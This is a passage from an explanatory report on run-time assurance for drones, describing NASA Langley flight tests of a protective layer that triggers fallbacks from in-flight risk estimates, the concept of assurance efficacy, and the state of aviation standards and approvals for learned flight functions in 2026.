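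### Estimating the risk in flight

The loss-of-control estimate was the most elaborate. Once a second, the system estimated the likelihood of losing control from the wind and the health of the autopilot and motors. It then predicted where the drone would hit the ground and estimated the probability of a casualty from the number of people there, whether buildings sheltered them and how hard the drone would hit.

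The system sorted each of the two results into one of four classes and looked up the action in a table. If loss of control was "probable" (a likelihood of 10% to 50%) and the severity was "minor", the system sent the drone to its assigned landing point.

The tests put nobody at risk because the team flew over an empty range and added virtual buildings and crowds. To avoid damaging the drone, they left its motors working and gave the system a constant wind speed of 8 m/s as input. At that speed, it rated a loss of control as at least "probable". The estimated risk therefore changed mainly with the size of the virtual crowd below. This is a reasonable way to test the logic, but the flights don't show whether the casualty estimates are accurate.

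### What happened on two flights

In one flight, the system twice ordered the drone to hover because it was too close to a virtual building. When the drone then approached a crowd while also near a building, the system correctly followed its ranking and sent the drone to the assigned landing point. Finally, when the drone was above a denser crowd in a narrow gap between two buildings, the system ordered an immediate landing.

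After each intervention, the pilot disconnected the protective layer with a radio-controlled relay, flew past the hazard and reconnected it. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, describes an earlier design that gave the pilot a larger part in the decision. An early boundary warning made the drone hold its position until the pilot chose what to do, while an urgent warning made it land without waiting for the pilot.

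On the second flight, the protective layer intervened six times and the autopilot once. As the drone approached a building, the autopilot detected a weak signal from the ground station and began returning to a landing point on its own. The pilot took over and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. The drone therefore had two systems that could intervene, and only one followed NASA's ranking. Ancel and colleagues plan further work on coordinating such systems.

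A low battery triggered the last intervention. The system commanded an immediate landing, but the pilot flew the drone towards its launch point and landed there. At 5 m/s, a drone could fly the length of one 600-metre side of the test range in two minutes, so landing on the spot with 200 seconds of battery left may not be the safest choice, especially over people.

### Where the ranking could go wrong

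A fixed ranking has two weaknesses that the pilot's interventions hid. First, it ranks actions by urgency without checking them against every active hazard. When the drone was close to both a crowd and a building, the order to fly to the landing point overrode the order to hover. As long as the crowd remained a hazard, the obstacle monitor could not stop the drone from hitting the building on its way.

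The immediate landing is also questionable. If the crowd below had been real, the drone would have started descending towards it. Landing could still be the best option if a crash were imminent, but not if the drone could safely fly a little further. A better rule would first reject any fallback that another active hazard makes unsafe, then rank the rest.

The other weakness is that every fallback was a mode of the commercial autopilot that the layer was supervising. If the autopilot crashed, the monitor would take more than 10 seconds to detect the loss of the autopilot's regular signal, and a drone flying at 5 m/s covers over 50 metres in that time. The monitor would then order the failed autopilot to land. In the failure-rate example, this is a shared cause. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete system would need a separate, highly trusted controller for such failures.

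### What the tests establish

Within these limits, the software produced results at least once a second without significant delays, and the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases. Before the flights, the team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases. They narrowed these to 472 relevant failures and then to 92 distinct ones, tested each in simulation, fixed the design errors they found and repeated all the tests.

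The flights were not meant to test what the autopilot did after it changed mode, and in the two flights described the pilot usually took over quickly. They show that the monitor could select and start a fallback, but give much less evidence that the fallback would have ended safely. The commercial autopilot wasn't a learned function, although the layer would work the same way around one.

### Assurance efficacy

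Neogi and colleagues at Langley also propose comparing protective measures by their "assurance efficacy", the amount by which a measure reduces the risk from a particular hazard relative to doing nothing. Each value applies to a measure within a particular design, because the same landing manoeuvre reduces risk less if the monitor triggers it too late.

They warn against adding up the risk reductions for different hazards. Suppose a drone has a 2% chance of hitting a person and a 30% chance of damaging itself. One measure cuts the chance of hitting a person to 0.5%, and another cuts the chance of damage to 10%. The second measure prevents far more bad outcomes, but only the first protects people.

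For this reason, assurance efficacy gives only a partial ranking. Two measures are not comparable if they deal with different hazards. They are also not comparable if one makes an accident less likely and the other makes it less severe, even if the calculated reduction in risk is the same.

Neogi and colleagues are wary of quantifying risk at all, because nobody can yet validate the estimates for such new aircraft. They suggest that a simple, independent measure against one hazard may score better than several measures with complicated rules for choosing between them. This is sensible advice for designers, but it doesn't yet give an authority a measurement it could use. Ancel and colleagues report which fallback ran and when, but don't calculate how much each one reduced the risk.

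### Rules, drafts and approvals in late 2026

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published voluntary standard |
| Brat and Pai's recommendations | Published preliminary advice from NASA |
| European proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, not adopted as of September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, on developing machine-learning systems | Draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 |
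| ASTM guide to monitoring safety in flight | Draft, begun in January 2025 |

Europe has made the most visible progress towards rules. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reports that the first proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed the first proposal alongside a proposed new issue of its machine learning guidance.

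EASA's proposed framework may not cover the most autonomous aircraft. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them. An unsupervised refuelling aircraft seems to fall outside both categories.

ED-324/ARP6983 covers how engineers develop a learned function, so it could supply the evidence that NASA wants in addition to run-time assurance. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing it together. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish it in June 2026. Publication alone would not make it an accepted way to comply with any authority's rules.

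It may also not fully cover some of the controllers described earlier. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the new standard, with a target date of June 2027. Boeing trained its collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning, and Hobbs and colleagues planned to use it for their formation-flying network.

The tasks the Langley drone performed also lack an accepted standard. ASTM (2025) says in the outline of its draft guide that no existing standard explains how to monitor certain faults, assess their effect on risk and deal with them during flight.

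Staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) co-wrote the 2016 autopilot paper and helped to revise F3269. Their participation suggests interest, but it isn't the agency's approval. The FAA has allowed some drone deliveries, including Wing's from 2019, but Neogi and colleagues explain that it waived airworthiness requirements for the early operations. Those permissions therefore don't show that it accepts run-time assurance in place of the usual certification.

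The FAA seems to have published no rule that accepts F3269 as sufficient for a learned flight function, and the US military seems to have published no such change to its airworthiness criteria. Military authorities have more freedom to accept a risk. The 2021 naval summit agreed on a design for one refuelling task, but that agreement was not a clearance.

Run-time assurance has a record in routine service. Brat and Pai cite Auto GCAS and software that checks satellite navigation signals for errors. But Auto GCAS guards against a qualified pilot's mistakes, and the navigation software checks signals from a conventional system. There appears to be no public case of an authority granting routine clearance to a learned flight function because a monitor and a fallback keep it within limits.
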